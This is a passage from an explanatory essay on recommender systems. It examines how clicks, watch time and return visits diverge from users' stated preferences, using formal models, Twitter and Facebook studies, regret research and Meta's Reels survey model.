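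All four opinions are sincere. What he wants in the moment and how he judges the video afterwards both favour showing it to him, while his considered aim and moral judgement count against it. Economists have formal models for some of these conflicts, but a platform has to decide which opinion to serve before it can measure how well it is doing.

What a user wants in the moment deserves some respect. People often open an app because they are tired and want to be amused, and they may resent repeated reminders of their ambitions. The weakness of a momentary wish is that the user forms it before seeing the item, often from a title and a picture.

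Judgements made afterwards rest on better information, but they raise the question of how long to wait. Mizzaro cites a study by Sandore in which library users judged relevance about two weeks after a search, on the view that the relevance worth measuring is what people see once they have solved their problem. That delay makes sense for a search made for a purpose, but few people could say anything useful about a clip they watched two weeks ago among several hundred others.

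Judging items one at a time can also miss conflicts with what a user wants on reflection. The student might enjoy each of 40 videos, truthfully say so each time, and still regret the evening. No question about a single video would reveal this, because he objects to how much he watched in total.

Moral judgements differ from the other kinds because they are partly about other people. Someone can believe that a report on a famine deserves a huge audience but not want to see it before bed. Such a judgement has more to do with what a platform should promote in general than with what is relevant to one user. For user-defined relevance, the user's judgement of an item afterwards and their considered aim seem to be better guides. When these conflict, the user has a better claim than the platform to decide between them, though the user may be undecided.

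### Are stated preferences any truer than behaviour?

A sceptic may reply that a platform can learn this only by asking people, and that their answers are no more truthful than their clicks. People like to appear serious, so they may praise a documentary they never finish and say they dislike the gossip they read every day. Mark Zuckerberg has remarked that people engage more with borderline posts even when they later say they dislike them. That is equally consistent with the posts leaving people worse off and with people enjoying them but being embarrassed to admit it.

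Answers also depend on how a question is worded. Staff at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues wrote up had often found that people answer quite differently when asked whether a post makes them angry and whether it would anger other people. Survey designers use indirect questions like the second because people are reluctant to admit things about themselves. But the two questions also call for different judgements, since a calm reader may honestly say that a post doesn't anger them and correctly predict that it will infuriate others. Similarly, the student with the prank video would answer yes to "Do you like this post?" and no to "Is this post good for the world?", another pair of questions from the workshop. Some of the apparent unreliability in surveys comes from expecting the same answer to questions that call for different judgements.

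Other faults are unrelated to what people value. Several participants said they struggle to get any answers except four and five on five-point scales. A post can be "worth your time" without being excellent, so that wording doesn't separate good posts from excellent ones. To spread the answers out, YouTube has used a five-point scale with four favourable options, from "good" to "absolutely outstanding".

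The platform also writes the survey questions. Cunningham and colleagues observe that it can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers justify a more controversial change to the ranking. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose the wording "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. If so, the survey was useful for demoting misinformation but was poor evidence that users had independently asked for the demotion.

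These objections show that survey answers contain errors, but not that behaviour is a more accurate measure, since behaviour is just as sensitive to presentation. A new thumbnail changes how many people click on a video even though the video is the same, and autoplay adds viewing that nobody chose.

Embarrassment and generous wording distort different survey results. Embarrassment can explain why people deny liking gossip or cruelty. It is a much weaker explanation for why someone would click on "You won't believe what this dog did" and then call the video a waste of time, since there is little shame in liking dogs. A gap between clicks and answers is therefore better evidence of a real difference when the content is harmless clickbait than when it is scandal. Comparisons between posts are also more reliable than totals. Generous wording tends to raise the answers for every post, so it distorts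 a claim that 80% of users found their feed worthwhile more than a finding that they preferred one video to another.

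## Why can behaviour mislead about what people want?

Clicks and watch time can mislead even a platform that wants to please its users. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare such a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps and refills it. The host can't tell from the empty bowl whether the guest loved the crisps or was hoping the host would move the bowl out of reach.

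### Scrolling against one's own judgement

Kleinberg and colleagues built a mathematical model in which a user has two selves. The impulsive self, "system 1", reacts only to the item on the screen. The reflective self, "system 2", thinks ahead about whether the session is worth the time. Each item appeals to the impulsive self with probability p, and when it does, the user goes on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness".

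The reflective self gets an average value v from each item for as long as it is interested. After each item it stays interested with probability q. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it. Every item also costs W, the value of whatever the user could have done instead. On average, a session then has this length and this value to the reflective self:

length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

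value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the items the reflective self wanted. The second covers the items the user watched afterwards because the impulsive self kept going. These later items make the session longer but less valuable.

Suppose a man opens an app to see the goals from tonight's match. He wants only one clip, so q is 0. With invented numbers, that clip is worth 0.75 to him, and each clip he watches takes up time worth 0.175 to him. His sessions average 1/(1 − p) clips.

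| Chance that a clip draws him on (p) | Average clips per session | Value of the session to him |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | +0.575 |
| 0.5 | 2 | +0.40 |
| 0.75 | 4 | +0.05 |
| 0.9 | 10 | −1.00 |

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 lengthens the session from 2 clips to 10, but the average net value of a clip falls from +0.2 to −0.1. A platform that judged its content by session length would count this as a fivefold improvement.

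But the reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and in the model it correctly anticipates what a session will be worth. A man who expected to lose 1.00 would stay away. Engagement therefore peaks at about 4.3 clips per session, where the value to him is exactly zero, and drops to nothing beyond that point. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever a platform can vary only the moreishness of its content, the version with the most engagement leaves the user no better off than staying away would. The platform sees sessions get steadily longer until the user abruptly quits. The researchers think this may explain why people who announce that they are deleting their accounts are often among the heaviest users.

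The model assumes that people accurately predict their own behaviour, but real people may be worse at this. Someone who expects to watch two clips but watches ten will open the app anyway and lose 1.00 each time. The assumption makes the model more optimistic than it may look, because it rules out the last row of the table.

More engagement can also mean that users are better off. If the platform finds items that the reflective self goes on enjoying, q rises, and sessions become longer and more valuable. Value can rise with moreishness too, up to a point, if the more moreish items are more enjoyable. The platform can't tell from session length alone which of these changes has taken place.

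The paper proves that the most engaging content can differ from the most valuable content for only two reasons. It may be more moreish, or it may hold the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item. The second can happen without any lapse of self-control, as when a user watches a long series of instructional videos that teaches no more than one short video would have. The paper also proves that maximising engagement comes close to maximising value if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable.

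Platforms have some ways to tell whether their content is moreish. If sessions get longer while fewer people open the app, moreishness is a likely cause. A reminder to take a break gives users a chance to reflect and leave, so if many leave at that point, impulse was probably keeping them there. Autoplay has the opposite effect, so if switching it on increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

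The model shows that a well-meaning platform can make its users worse off by giving them more of what they consume. Finding out how often this happens requires audits of real feeds and experiments on self-control. The model also assumes that only the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones, which is contestable.

### Settling for what most people like

Behaviour can mislead even when nobody regrets their choices. A view counts the same whether the viewer was mildly pleased or delighted, so a platform that counts views has little reason to look for items that would delight a minority.

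A model with two kinds of content shows how this affects people with unusual tastes. Whenever someone opens the app, the platform shows two items, and the user picks the better one or does something else. Popular items have about the same value for everyone. Niche items are very valuable to a small share of users and nearly worthless to the rest, and at first the platform doesn't know which users are in which group.

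Suppose that 10% of users love videos about restoring old clocks. A popular video is worth 1 to anyone who watches it, while a clock video is worth 5 to a fan and nothing to anyone else. If the platform shows two popular videos, all users watch something on 84% of their visits. If it shows one of each kind, the fans choose the clock video and still watch on 84% of visits, but the other users have only one video worth watching and watch it on 80% of visits.

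Over 100 visits by a typical mix of users, showing two popular videos produces 84 views with a total value of 84, while showing a mixed pair produces about 80 views with a total value of 114. A platform that maximises views would always show two popular videos. It would never find out who the clock fans are, and they would appear satisfied in its data because they watch as often as everyone else.

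The platform can fix this by showing mixed pairs early on and seeing who picks the clock video. After a few visits it can go back to popular pairs for most users while still showing clock videos to the fans. Views return to 84 per 100 visits, and their total value rises to about 118. The trial loses few views because every mixed pair still includes a popular video, and the loss would be very small to a platform that plans for the coming year. But a platform that cares only about views has no reason to accept even a small loss, since in this example it never recovers the lost views.

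That last point holds only if the fans would have watched something anyway. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), a study of Netflix, includes a model in which they might not have. When the recommender in the model fails to identify a user's best title, it suggests the most popular one. A more precise recommender directs more users to their best title, and total engagement rises because some of them would otherwise have watched nothing. A company that wanted only engagement would then have a motive to serve niche tastes. People with such tastes should fare worst on platforms where they readily settle for whatever is popular.

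### What a click records

A platform also has to interpret individual actions, and the same action can have different causes. Someone may tap on a headline because the subject interests them, because the headline leaves out a key detail, because they doubt that it is true, or by accident. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) point out in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* that some people on Twitter, where Belli worked, "favourite" a tweet to bookmark it or to end a conversation.

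Quick reactions may also have too much influence on a ranking because they are easier to predict than considered judgements. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that this is because quick reactions are more frequent and vary less from person to person. The weighted sums that platforms use for ranking suggest how this could happen. Suppose a platform predicts both whether a user will tap on a post and whether they will be glad they read it. Its estimates for tapping range from 0.02 to 0.30, but it has so little data on gladness that it estimates 0.50 for every post. The gladness term then adds the same amount to every score, so tapping alone determines the order, however much weight the platform gives to gladness. Lerman argues from theory and doesn't measure how strong this tendency is on any platform.

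### Learning from its own choices

Users can react only to what a system shows them, so data on their behaviour reflects the system's earlier recommendations as well as their tastes. Researchers call this exposure bias.

Suppose one viewer in ten would like each of two videos. The platform shows each video to 20 people, and by chance A gets three likes and B gets one. The platform now estimates that 15% of viewers like A and 5% like B, so it shows A to another 1,000 people and B to no one else. About 100 of the 1,000 like A, which brings its estimate down to the correct 10%, while the estimate for B stays at 5%. A platform tends to correct estimates that are too high, because it keeps showing those items, but it may never correct one that is too low.

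This creates a feedback loop, in which data on people's behaviour trains the algorithm, the algorithm selects what they see, and what they see affects their behaviour. Lerman illustrates the loop with the MusicLab experiment, in which participants evaluated songs by unknown artists. The site ranked the songs by how often earlier participants had downloaded them, so songs that did well early on moved up and attracted more downloads. A few songs came to dominate, but a song's popularity varied widely between identical versions of the site. The songs' quality, which the researchers measured in a control group, was a poor predictor of popularity.

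MusicLab's ranking wasn't personalised, so the experiment can't show how strong the loop is in a modern feed. But a similar loop can form within one person's feed. If someone likes two boxing clips in their first week, the platform shows them more boxing and collects more data about their taste in boxing. A month later, most of their likes are for boxing clips. This seems to confirm the platform's first guess, but most of the clips they saw were of boxing.

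Comparing rates instead of totals helps because it accounts for how often the platform showed each kind of item. It doesn't help with items the platform has never shown. To learn about those, the platform has to show some items that its current estimates don't favour, for example by choosing them at random, and users get worse recommendations in the meantime.

### Anchoring many signals to one

Milli and colleagues used randomly chosen items to estimate how strongly each action on Twitter indicates that a user values an item. They treated value as a yes-or-no matter that cannot be observed directly. They interpreted the other actions using one whose meaning they trusted, called the anchor. Their anchor was the "See less often" button on notifications recommending a tweet, which they assumed nobody presses on a notification they value.

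Some invented numbers show how an anchor can give meaning to other actions. Suppose that, among people who open a notification and don't value it, 2% press the button. Among all the people who open one, 1% press it. Since 1% is half of 2%, half of these people must not have valued the notification. Among people who open one and then reply to the tweet, only 0.2% press the button, so about a tenth of them didn't value it and nine-tenths did. A reply is therefore much stronger evidence of value than opening the notification. The calculation is:

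share who didn't value it = share who pressed the button ÷ share who press it when they don't value it

Nobody can observe the 2% directly, so Milli and colleagues estimated it by comparing notifications that Twitter sent at random with notifications that its algorithm chose. They had to assume what share of each kind users valued, and settled on none of the random ones and half of the chosen ones.

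They applied the method to three days of data from millions of Twitter users. Before counting any actions, they put the chance that a user valued a notification at 50%. The estimate rose to 65% if the user clicked on it, 77% if they watched a video in the tweet, 84% if they followed a link, 93% if they replied and 95% if they lingered for more than 12 seconds. The method can also interpret combinations of actions, which a sum with one fixed weight per action can't do. Spending a long time in the app was a strong sign of value (91%) if the user had come in by opening the notification on their phone's home screen, but a weaker one (64%) if they had clicked on it inside the app, since they were already using Twitter.

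Strangely, in a simpler version of the model, most actions lowered the estimated chance that the user valued the notification, and a click brought it down to 32%. The researchers realised that people often click on a notification to find out what it is before they press "See less often", so clicking had looked like a sign of dislike. They therefore let the chance of pressing the button depend on whether the user had already clicked on the notification or opened it. The change makes sense, but it weakens the main evidence for the method, which is that the final estimates look plausible, because the researchers had already used plausibility to choose between versions.

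The 93% figure for replies calls for caution because people often reply in anger. Someone who enjoys an argument, or can't resist one, is unlikely to press "See less often" on the tweet that started it. The method uses that button as its anchor for value, so it counts an item as valued if people regret the time they spent on it but wouldn't ask to see fewer like it. The exact percentages also depend on the assumption that every random notification was worthless. Milli and colleagues suggest checking such a measure against user surveys, but they left that for later work.

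### When behaviour is good evidence

Behavioural data is more plentiful than survey data and harder to fake for long. Anyone can tick a box to say they love documentaries, but they would have to watch hours of them to produce a matching watch history.

Users find it hard to correct a platform's mistakes because they have to refuse things they would enjoy now to get better recommendations later. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) extends the two-selves model to users who try to steer the algorithm by refusing some of what it offers. For example, a person may want calm music while working but also be a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. Suppose this person listens to ten songs on average once the singer comes on, compared with four when the music is calm. A platform that maximises listening will then recommend the singer unless the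 user turns the singer down more than 60% of the time.

Shirali proves that users benefit from steering the algorithm only if they plan far enough ahead, and that other users end up with whatever serves the algorithm's objective. How far ahead they must plan depends partly on other users, because the algorithm bases its first guess about a newcomer on them. A low-effort way to signal disapproval, such as a button that takes one extra click, makes steering much easier. Without one, a platform can't safely assume it has understood users because they go along with its recommendations.

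Return visits may be the best behavioural evidence of what people want, if opening an app is as deliberate a choice as many in the industry think. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), another study of Netflix, accepts that higher retention should reflect a greater benefit to consumers. But it makes no precise claim about that benefit, because people could make the same choices for different reasons.

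Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, propose a way to separate two of those motives. In their model, every visit raises the rate at which the user comes back, and the increase fades over time. Part of it comes from impulse and fades quickly. The rest comes from the value of what the user saw, and fades slowly:

visit rate = baseline + sum over past visits of (a₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + a₂β₂e^(−β₂s))

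Here, s is the time since a past visit, a₁ and a₂ are the strengths of the impulsive and the valued effect, and β₁ and β₂ are the speeds at which they fade. In most of the researchers' tests, β₁ was 4 and β₂ was 1, so after one unit of time the impulsive effect has shrunk to about 2% of its initial strength, while the valued effect is still at 37%. For example, a piece of gossip might bring someone back the same evening, and a good recipe might bring them back at the weekend. A platform could compare what users saw with when they returned, estimate which items have the lasting effect, and rank by that.

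The researchers, who all worked at Meta, prove that enough data would reveal both effects under certain conditions. One condition is that what the platform shows doesn't depend on when the user visited before, which is hard to meet for a feed that learns from every visit. In their tests on simulated users, ranking by the estimated lasting effect gave users the highest value possible. Ranking by both effects together gave them almost half as much when impulse and value conflicted even slightly.

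The simulated visits came from the same model that the method assumes, so these tests show that the calculation works, but not that people behave as the model describes. The tests also used a lot of data. One had 1,024 sequences of 1,000 sessions each for a single simulated user. A person who opened an app ten times a day would need about 280 years to produce that much data. A platform would probably have to pool data from similar users, as Agarwal and colleagues suggest.

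Return visits are also hard to trace back to particular recommendations. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) looked at people who had used a platform on at most one day a week for two weeks. Only about 4% of them used it on at least three days a week for the next two weeks, so there were few successes to learn from. Once the analysis accounted for how many items people had seen, several shallow forms of engagement switched between predicting a return and predicting the opposite, but saving items still predicted a return.

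The argument from return visits fails when people come back out of habit. Someone who has opened the same app on the train every morning for three years may do so whatever it showed them the day before, and those visits are no evidence of which items they value. The problem is worse if some items build habits. A daily streak or a run of cliffhangers could affect returns for as long as something useful does, and the method would then count that effect as value. Agarwal and colleagues say they don't model long-term addictive use, and in their simulations the estimates became very poor when impulse and value faded at the same speed. Kleinberg and colleagues leave habit to future work, though they cite research suggesting that it plays a major part in overuse. Waiting longer doesn't solve the problem, because even in a year-long holdout experiment, a version of the app that formed habits and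 one that people valued could both end up with more returning users.

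## How far apart are the feed and what users say they want?

Behaviour alone can't show how well a platform serves its users, so researchers have asked people about items from their own feeds. The gap they find ranges from small to large, depending largely on the kind of post and on what the researchers compare the feed with.

### Ranked tweets and the newest tweets

The most careful test took place on Twitter in February 2023. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, recruited 806 American users through a website that pays study participants. Milli had also led the earlier study of Twitter notifications, but this time the researchers worked outside the company. Participants installed a Chrome extension that collected the first ten tweets from their ranked feed and covered the page so they couldn't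 read them yet. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten tweets that would have come first in a chronological feed.

Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about every tweet. One question was whether they wanted to see tweets like it when they used Twitter. "Yes" counted as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1. Some people took part up to four times, so the researchers collected 1,730 pairs of feeds.

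| Average result | Newest tweets | Ranked tweets | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| User wants tweets like it (−1 to 1) | 0.51 | 0.53 | +0.06 |
| The same, political tweets only | 0.52 | 0.47 | −0.18 |
| Anger the author expressed (0 to 4) | 0.35 | 0.55 | +0.47 |
| Anger the reader felt (0 to 4) | 0.31 | 0.41 | +0.27 |
| Happiness the reader felt (0 to 4) | 0.94 | 1.03 | +0.12 |
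| Share of tweets hostile to the other political side | 8.5% | 11.6% | +0.24 |

The standard deviation here measures how much the averages varied from user to user. Overall, users slightly preferred the ranked tweets, by the equivalent of about two tweets in every hundred getting an answer one step higher, such as "yes" instead of "indifferent". With political tweets, users preferred the newest ones, by the equivalent of about six ranked tweets in every hundred getting an answer one step lower.

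Ranking greatly increased the number of posts people saw in Twitter's long-running holdout, but it seems to have had very little effect on how much they wanted the tweets it chose.

The ranked tweets were considerably angrier, especially the political ones, and over a third more of them attacked the other political side. After reading them, people felt slightly worse about the other side and slightly better about their own, although this doesn't establish a lasting effect on their attitudes. Readers also felt a little happier, so the ranking favoured emotional tweets in general. Participants judged the tweets' tone, but the results went in the same direction when the researchers had GPT-4, a language model, label the same tweets.

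People may have wanted fewer of the ranked political tweets because those tweets were angry, but the two feeds also differed in whose tweets they showed. News agencies and newspapers dominated the chronological feeds, led by Reuters and the New York Times. The most frequent author in the ranked feeds was Elon Musk, who owned Twitter by then. He appeared 1,387 times, more than four times as often as anyone else. The newsletter Platformer had reported that Twitter was artificially boosting Musk's tweets, which Musk denied. If the report was correct, the study partly measured the owner's influence rather than the effect of ranking by predicted engagement.

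### What users would have picked

Users who could pick each tweet would choose a better feed than the chronological one, which is only a convenient comparison. The averages give a rough idea of how much better. A score of 0.53 means that, in ten ranked tweets, the wanted ones outnumbered the unwanted ones by about five, so the user wanted between five and eight of the ten. The two feeds together contained about 18 different tweets, because some appeared in both, and someone with average answers wanted at least nine of them. That person could have filled nearly all ten places with wanted tweets. Twitter's ranking was only slightly better than the chronological feed, and well short of the best selection from the same 18 or so tweets.

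Milli and colleagues simulated a feed based on what users said they wanted. For each user, they took the ten tweets with that user's most favorable answers and broke ties at random. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, and its tweets were happier, less partisan and less hostile.

However, hostility fell mostly because the simulated feed had fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A left-leaning reader, for example, would tend to see fewer conservative attacks on the left but about as many progressive attacks on the right. Readers' feelings about either side did not differ significantly between this feed and Twitter's ranking. Users may well have got more of what they wanted, but that included attacks on the other side.

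When the researchers broke ties in favor of tweets that attacked nobody, instead of at random, hostility fell sharply and users didn't see more tweets from their own side. The tie-breaking rule matters a great deal here because users could give only three answers and said "yes" to more than half of the tweets. A platform using this rule could reduce hostility without overruling anyone's stated preference, because it would never put a tweet the user rejected above one they wanted.

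The simulation had an advantage over any platform because it used people's actual answers, which a platform would have to predict. It was also limited by its pool of tweets, about half of which Twitter's ranking had selected. The pool may therefore have contained few polite tweets from the other side, which users might have welcomed.

The participants weren't typical Twitter users either. All of them were willing to install software that read their feed, 77% leaned left, and 53% were under 35, compared with about a third of Twitter users in a national survey. They judged tweets one by one in a half-hour questionnaire on a desktop browser, whereas many people scroll on a phone and pass over most posts in a second or two. X has since rebuilt its ranking system, so the sizes of these differences may not hold for today's feed. The study's main strength is that the same people judged both sets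 of tweets without labels showing which was which.

### Young adults' news feeds

In the Twitter study, people said what they wanted for themselves. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, also asked people to choose for somebody else. Their participants were 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who got news from social media at least a few times a week.

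Participants first had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. The posts ranged from reputable news, fact-checks and science to conspiracy theories and fiercely partisan pages. They then saw eight new posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them, according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal news feed. Participants gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources, but while scrolling they hadn't engaged with those sources any more than with low-quality ones.

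The study can't show how common this gap is, because the researchers deliberately kept only people who had one. They counted someone as having a gap if the person engaged with low-quality news but gave that type of content no more than one coin. Of the people who reached this stage, 34 met the test and four didn't, but the test is easy to meet. Ten coins divided among eight posts comes to 1.25 coins each, so a person who spread their coins almost evenly could qualify by tapping on a single partisan post.

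In interviews afterwards, each participant chose one of three fictional young people (a liberal activist, an undecided free thinker or a conservative) and designed a feed for that person from 15 posts, discarding any they thought unsuitable. Participants tended to put trustworthy sources near the top. Their feeds resembled one sorted by the posts' total engagement even less than randomly ordered feeds did, and most participants found their own feeds more satisfying. The engagement-sorted feed wasn't personalised, so it was a crude stand-in for a real one.

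The feeds that participants designed mixed left-wing and right-wing sources about as much as the engagement-sorted feed did. In the Twitter simulation, by contrast, using users' own answers removed many posts from the other political side. One likely reason is that the tasks differed. Someone may think that an undecided 18-year-old should read both Fox News and CNN, but still skip one of them in their own feed. A platform that asked people what a good feed looks like could therefore produce a more balanced ranking than one that asked what they want to see next.

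When asked why engagement and values diverge, participants mostly blamed the platforms. They said controversy attracts reactions and platforms make money from it. They also thought highly opinionated people react most and so have too much influence on the ranking. Platform staff have described the same problem. One participant liked a conspiracy post and then received many similar ones.

These explanations may be right about real feeds, but they don't explain the gap in the survey, because no algorithm had chosen the eight posts for the participants and nobody earned more if a participant tapped on the conspiracy theory. Some of the gap seems to come from what catches people's attention, even before a platform learns from it.

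Four participants produced feeds much like the engagement-sorted one. Two did so on purpose because they were thinking like a social media company, which would want people to stay as long as possible. The other two wanted an educational and trustworthy feed but didn't know which news sources were reliable. A platform would have misunderstood what those two wanted if it had asked them to pick individual posts, and it would have had to judge the sources for them if it had asked about their aims instead.

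### Viewing that people regret

Regret is a stronger complaint than a lukewarm rating, but it is harder to link to a ranking system. In 2021 Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, published the *YouTube Regrets Report*, a study in which volunteers reported YouTube videos they regretted watching. More than 37,000 people had installed Mozilla's browser extension, according to its *News Byte*. The study found that 71% of the volunteers' reports were about videos YouTube had recommended.

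That number is weaker evidence against YouTube's recommendations than it seems, because they account for most viewing on the site anyway. Tubefilter (2021) credited this objection to the journalist Casey Newton, and Mozilla's own report mentions a YouTube executive's estimate that at least 70% of watch time came from recommendations. By that estimate, recommended videos drew complaints roughly in proportion to their share of watch time. Mozilla's finding that volunteers were 40% more likely to report a recommended video than one they had searched for is more informative. But people who search for a video know what they are looking for, so some of this difference would probably exist with any recommender.

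More recent studies record what people do on their phones and ask them about it soon afterwards. *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (Guo, Fu and colleagues, 2024) followed 17 Android users for a week. An app took a screenshot every five seconds during a sample of their phone sessions, and each evening the participants rated how much they regretted each of those sessions. A language model sorted 34,313 screenshots from social media apps by activity, such as sending messages, searching, or viewing posts from followed accounts.

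Participants were most likely to regret viewing recommended posts and comments. Comparing types of content is more useful than comparing whole apps, because one app can contain both a friend's message and a stranger's video. When participants said they had opened an app to communicate with someone, they ended up doing something else on social media more than 60% of the time. They regretted sessions slightly more when they had strayed from their original purpose. Regret was associated with recommended content, but people may also turn to recommendations when they are already bored or putting something off.

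In *Before You Scroll Again*, Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026) compared how much people regretted using different social media apps. Over a week, 21 participants, mostly undergraduates, rated their regret from 1 to 7 after a total of 1,445 sessions. The average was 3.46, a little below the midpoint. YouTube had the highest average, at 3.80, followed by TikTok at 3.61, while X averaged 2.53 and LinkedIn 1.70. Half of the sessions were on Instagram. TikTok, X, LinkedIn and three other apps together had only 266 sessions, so one or two unhappy users could have shifted their averages considerably.

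More importantly, the study found that regret correlated only weakly with session length (0.20, where 1 would be a perfect match). The correlation was stronger (0.48) when participants compared the time they had spent with the time they had intended to spend. Ahmed and colleagues also cite an earlier study of 86,402 app sessions in which session length didn't predict how meaningful or problematic a session felt. In their own study, regret was about 0.3 points higher between midnight and ten in the morning, even after they accounted for those sessions being longer.

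A platform records how long someone stays, but usually not how long they meant to stay. If the correlations hold more widely, the platform could shorten the average session by several minutes without reducing regret much, or lengthen sessions that people are happy with. But participants reported their regret and their intended time in the same survey. Annoyance with themselves may have distorted both answers, which would make the link look stronger than it is.

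Regret can also occur within a single video. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses "tolerance" for what happens when people carry on with an item after realising they don't want it. In a Chinese survey with 2,879 valid responses, 59% said they felt frustrated, or felt they had wasted their time, when they spent a long time on recommended items and then found they weren't interested. This figure doesn't show how often that happens. The respondents also came through a site for software developers, who may notice a recommender's faults more than most people do.

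Zou and colleagues then tested whether a video-sharing service with millions of users could act on this. They stopped treating signs of tolerance, such as watching much less of a video than usual, as ordinary signs of interest. The share of users who came back the next day rose by up to 0.67%. The increase is small, but it suggests that the service had been counting some unwanted viewing as success.

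There is little evidence about the general population beyond polls. In Verasight's *How often people see unwanted or harmful content while scrolling* (2026), 52% of 1,000 American adults said they came across unwanted or emotionally harmful material on short-video platforms at least sometimes. Because the question covers both kinds of material, an answer could refer to a tedious dance clip or to footage of a fatal accident.

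### Interests on Facebook and Instagram Reels

Platforms can survey a random sample of users inside the app instead of relying on small groups of volunteers. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes one such survey on Reels, Facebook's short-video feed, which asks viewers, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Viewers answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta weights the answers to correct for the kinds of people who ignore surveys, then converts each answer into a yes or a no.

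Meta compared these answers with the rules of thumb it had used to infer people's interests. When the rules identified a video as matching someone's interests, the person agreed only 48.3% of the time. The rules identified 45.4% of the videos that did match, and were right about 59.5% of videos overall. Meta then trained a new model on the survey answers, which raised these figures to 63.2%, 66.1% and 71.5%, respectively.

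Both sets of figures imply that about 39% of the videos in the test matched the viewer's interests. For every 1,000 videos, the results would look roughly like this:

| | Old rules | Model trained on surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Videos identified as matching | 369 | 411 |
| Of these, videos that did match | 178 | 260 |
| Matching videos missed | 215 | 133 |

Picking 369 videos at random would have found about 145 matches, only 33 fewer than the old rules found. Guessing that no video matched would have been right 61% of the time, slightly more often than the rules were.

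The old rules performed poorly, but engagement is still useful for identifying interests. Meta doesn't explain what the rules were, but they were not its ranking formula. The new model mainly used predictions that the ranking system already made, largely about likes, watching and other behaviour. Behavioural data therefore contained much more information about people's interests than the rules had extracted, and the survey answers helped Meta interpret it. Some of the remaining errors probably come from the survey answers, since people don't always rate the same item the same way twice.

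The 39% figure is also hard to judge because Meta doesn't say which answers on the five-point scale it counted as a match. If only a 5 counted, 39% would be impressive, but if a 3 was enough, it would be rather low. The figure can't be compared directly with the Twitter results, where users said "yes" to more than half of the tweets, because that survey asked whether people wanted to see similar ones. A viewer who loves cookery could say that a bad cookery video matched their interests and still not want another like it. *Retentive Relevance* (2025) describes another survey measure Meta has tried, which is linked to return visits.

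When Meta added the new model to its ranking and tested it on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. Part of the gap on Facebook evidently came from prediction errors, which Meta could reduce without losing engagement.

On Instagram Reels, videos that matched viewers' declared interests got more likes but less watch time. *CLEAR* (2026) compares videos recommended because of an interest the viewer had declared with the other videos recommended to such viewers. People liked 11.55% of the matching videos and 9.90% of the others. On the buttons for rating recommendations, they gave matching videos 6.4 positive responses for every negative one, compared with about three for other videos. Yet they spent 10% less time on each matching video and were slightly more likely to skip it within three seconds. The comparison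 wasn't a randomised experiment, so differences between the videos, such as length, may explain some of this. Still, a value model that relied mainly on likes would tend to move the matching videos up the feed, while one that relied mainly on watch time would tend to move them down.

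## Why does better filtering need more and more data?

Meta's survey of Reels viewers suggests that part of the gap between what a feed shows and what its users want is ordinary prediction error. Platforms usually try to reduce this error by collecting more data. They keep needing more because the pool of items keeps growing and people's tastes are far more detailed than a few clicks can reveal.

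### A hundred good items in a growing pool

Suppose 100 items in a pool are relevant to a user. A filter finds 90 of them but also passes 0.1% of the other items.

| Items in the pool | Relevant items passed | Other items passed | Share of passed items that are relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 90 | about 100 | 47% |
| 10 million | 90 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |

The filter's error rate per item is the same in both cases, but the larger pool gives it a hundred times as many chances to make a mistake. To keep the share at 47%, the error rate would have to fall about a hundredfold, from 0.1% to 0.001%.

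This assumes that the number of relevant items stays at 100 while the pool grows. If relevant items grew as fast as the rest, the larger pool would contain 10,000 of them, and the share would stay at 47%. How fast they grow depends on the person. Someone who likes pop music will find new songs in every million uploads, whereas someone trying to repair a 1970s sewing machine may find nothing new. But the pop fan has no more time to listen than before, so the system has to choose the best few dozen songs from a much longer list of good ones.

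Cutting the error rate a hundredfold can take much less than a hundred times as much data. If each yes-or-no answer were perfectly reliable and ruled out half of the remaining irrelevant items, seven answers would be enough. But clicks are much less informative than that. People skip good videos for unrelated reasons, such as their train arriving, and the platform has no reactions to a video uploaded a minute ago.

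### How many ratings describe a taste?

Many recommender systems describe each user and item with numbers called factors. With two factors, a film might score 1.5 for humour and 0.5 for violence, and a user might score 2 for liking humour and −1 for liking violence. The system multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results, which gives 2 × 1.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 2.5. Real systems use many more factors and work them out from the ratings, so a factor needn't correspond to anything with a name.

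Imagine a table with a row for each of n users, a column for each of m items and a rating in every cell. If r factors explain all the ratings, the number of unknowns in the table is:

unknowns = r(n + m − r)

Each user and each item adds r unknowns. The formula subtracts r² because different factors can produce the same ratings. For example, doubling every user's score for humour and halving every film's would leave the ratings unchanged.

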